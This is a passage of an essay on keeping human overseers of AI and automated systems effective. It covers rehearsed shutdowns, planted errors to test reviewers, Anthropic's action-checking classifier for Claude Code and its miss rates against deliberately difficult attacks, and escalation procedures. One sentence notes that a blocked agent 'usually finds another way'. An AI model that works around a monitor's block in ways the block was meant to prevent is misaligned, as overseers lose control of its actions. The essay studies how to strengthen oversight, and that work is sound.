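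On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop software that was sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and it lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the update reactivated an old function that kept buying and selling.

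Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse. The Commission found that the firm lacked adequate procedures to guide them in such an incident. Knight had also sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but it had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

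Most of the damage to Knight came from orders that the market had already filled, so a button that cancelled unexecuted orders would not by itself have saved the firm. Staff also had to disconnect the faulty system from the market before they understood the fault. A rehearsal could have taught them to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's September incident involved a similar delay.

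A company that uses AI agents could hold such a rehearsal by stopping a live system at an unannounced time, measuring how long the stop takes, and continuing the work by hand. Working by hand matters because a system is harder to stop once nobody can do the work without it. The drill would interrupt real work, but the company would learn how disruptive a real stop would be.

### Planting problems to see who notices

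Airport security has used seeded tests for decades. Software adds a fake image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. The tests measure how many planted threats each screener catches during ordinary work, and make threats seem less rare.

The evidence that planting improves detection comes mainly from laboratories. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback followed each answer. Afterwards, people were more willing to report rare targets, even without feedback. It is much harder to show that false images help airport screeners find real weapons, because nobody knows how many get through.

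A few planted cases may not be enough to keep people alert, even if they are enough to measure performance. In the mammogram study, cancer remained rare even with the planted cases, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers. An employer may have to plant far more cases, or group them in short practice sessions.

Planted failures can also teach people to check a machine. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned about failures. But they still didn't check everything they should have, and a short experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

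Planting errors to test reviewers suits AI review well, because reviewers make many decisions and a computer can easily produce plausible errors. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of planted errors and an inattentive one catches 60%. If their employer plants 20 errors a month for each reviewer and investigates anyone who catches 14 or fewer, it would wrongly suspect the careful reviewer in about 1% of months and detect the inattentive one in about 87%. For a reviewer who makes 4,000 decisions a month, the tests would take up one decision in 200.

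The planted errors must be harmless even if she approves them, as they were in Anthropic's experiment. They must also resemble real errors, or she will learn to recognise the tests and pass them without checking anything else.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers might later use to rate employees. They also warn that people may try to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose. An employer could reduce the risk of managers using the results for ratings by promising to use them only for training, but reviewers would have to believe the promise.

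A single planted error tests only whether a reviewer will override an output. To test whether she would halt the system, the employer has to plant a series of errors and see whether she recognises a pattern. Most physicians in the heart-sound experiment would probably have passed the first test and failed the second.

### Fewer decisions, or less practice?

An employer could also stop asking people to make routine decisions. Anthropic has done this with Claude Code, where an automated classifier now checks each action by default. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

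Anthropic's experiment strongly supports the change. Manual approval may have some training value, but at the rates in that experiment, that value would have to outweigh the harm of letting through about 750 more of every 1,000 dangerous commands. It probably doesn't, because people who approve commands without reading them aren't practising their judgement.

People also seem to dislike checking everything. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many started by checking every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. But some also liked choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark,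 so reviewers' preferences aren't a reliable guide to what catches errors. The workshops did not compare how many errors each approach found.

The case against the change is that routine checks may be a reviewer's last contact with the ordinary work, and so her last chance to learn what is normal. A Claude Code user is asked to approve actions again only after the classifier has blocked several, when the agent may be doing something unusual. By then the user may know little about what it has been doing.

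A filter also determines which problems people see. If it refers only borderline cases, nobody will look at an error that seems normal, such as the average that an agent calculated from a single fruit fly. The classifier still missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks after the safety organisation Apollo Research helped to strengthen it, down from 12% before. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

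Users may not spend the attention they save on anything more important. They seem to examine the agent's plans, since they often reject them. But at organisations that adopted the automated check, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If colleagues still review all of these, they have about a quarter more to read.

A compromise is to keep the classifier running and have people judge a small random sample of the actions it allows, with some planted errors mixed in. This would keep reviewers familiar with normal work and might reveal errors that the classifier misses. If one action in 100 were sampled, a programmer who used to approve 200 a day would judge two and might have time to read both.

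### Someone to report to, and time to practise

Some overseers see the problem and have the skill to deal with it, but suffer consequences for stopping. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists willingness as a condition of effective oversight, alongside authority, skill and an understanding of the situation. It proposes dividing oversight among people who deal with individual outputs, people who watch the system's performance over time, and compliance officers who enforce the rules.

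In the framework's example of a hiring system, a manager can ignore the AI's score for one applicant, while a technician or a compliance officer can stop the whole system. If the manager is under pressure to fill a job, somebody without that pressure can still act. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that nobody should oversee outputs from which they benefit. But dividing the work creates a risk that each person will leave the decision to another, as people did at Richmond. This risk was identified when the framework was applied to hiring.

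The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended a more specific protection for Chevron's engineers and inspectors, whose warnings about corroding pipes had not led to action. If managers reject or postpone a recommended repair, the person who proposed it should be able to take it to her own manager and then higher. The company should record who made the final decision and why. Whoever wants to continue then has to justify doing so, and the procedure requires little more than time and paperwork. Companies could use the same procedure when a reviewer wants to halt an AI system and her manager refuses.

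Investigators can also stop second-guessing people who halted something in good faith. When they review a decision to halt, they could ask only whether it was reasonable given what the person knew at the time, and study better alternatives in a separate report that doesn't name the person. They could review decisions to continue by the same standard, so that people who halt something aren't the only ones who have to explain themselves.

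Promises of protection mean little if managers behave differently. According to East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*, the president of the workers' union said that when workers tried to use their stop-work authority, managers would "try and talk you out of it" or override them. He had an interest in saying this, because he was negotiating with Chevron at the time to strengthen that authority. Even real protection may not be enough. Few pilots say their airline reprimands crews for going around, yet most crews still land when their approach is unstable.

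None of this helps an overseer who has lost her skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Half a day of practice every two weeks would take 5% of a full-time reviewer's hours. The skill-decay research suggests that practice should help, especially with judgement, but it doesn't show how much is enough.

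Practice time also has to be paid, or people will skip it when they are busy. Lean Blog reports that workers at a Toyota truck plant in Texas improve their own jobs when the line is down or on paid overtime. An employer could similarly use every halt of an AI system for practice, which would also make the halt seem less wasteful.

### What people have tried with AI

Of these remedies, the automated check has been tested most directly against human review of AI, although by the company that sells it. Anthropic's test with planted commands measured how many dangers people caught in a single session, but didn't show whether regular planting keeps people alert. OpenAI has used criteria fixed in advance, but nobody knows what it would have done without them. In the heart-sound experiment, asking physicians to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice did not protect them.

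Andon-style calls for help, rehearsed shutdowns, protection from second-guessing and paid manual work all remain largely untested with people who oversee AI. Mitchell and colleagues draw most of their proposals from research on other technology and expect organisations to need several of them at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applied its framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology to learn whether it was practical, not whether overseers then caught more errors.

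An employer that can adopt only one remedy should probably begin with seeded tests, because the results can show which other remedies it needs. If reviewers notice planted errors but approve them anyway, making it easier to call for help and protecting reviewers from blame are more promising than training. If reviewers miss the errors but catch them when offered a bonus, they need fewer decisions or better incentives. If they miss the errors even with a bonus, they may need practice or better information about what the system is doing.

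The employer should also decide beforehand what it will do about a bad result. Chevron's surveys had already shown signs of reluctance to stop work at the Richmond refinery, but no rule required the refinery to respond effectively.
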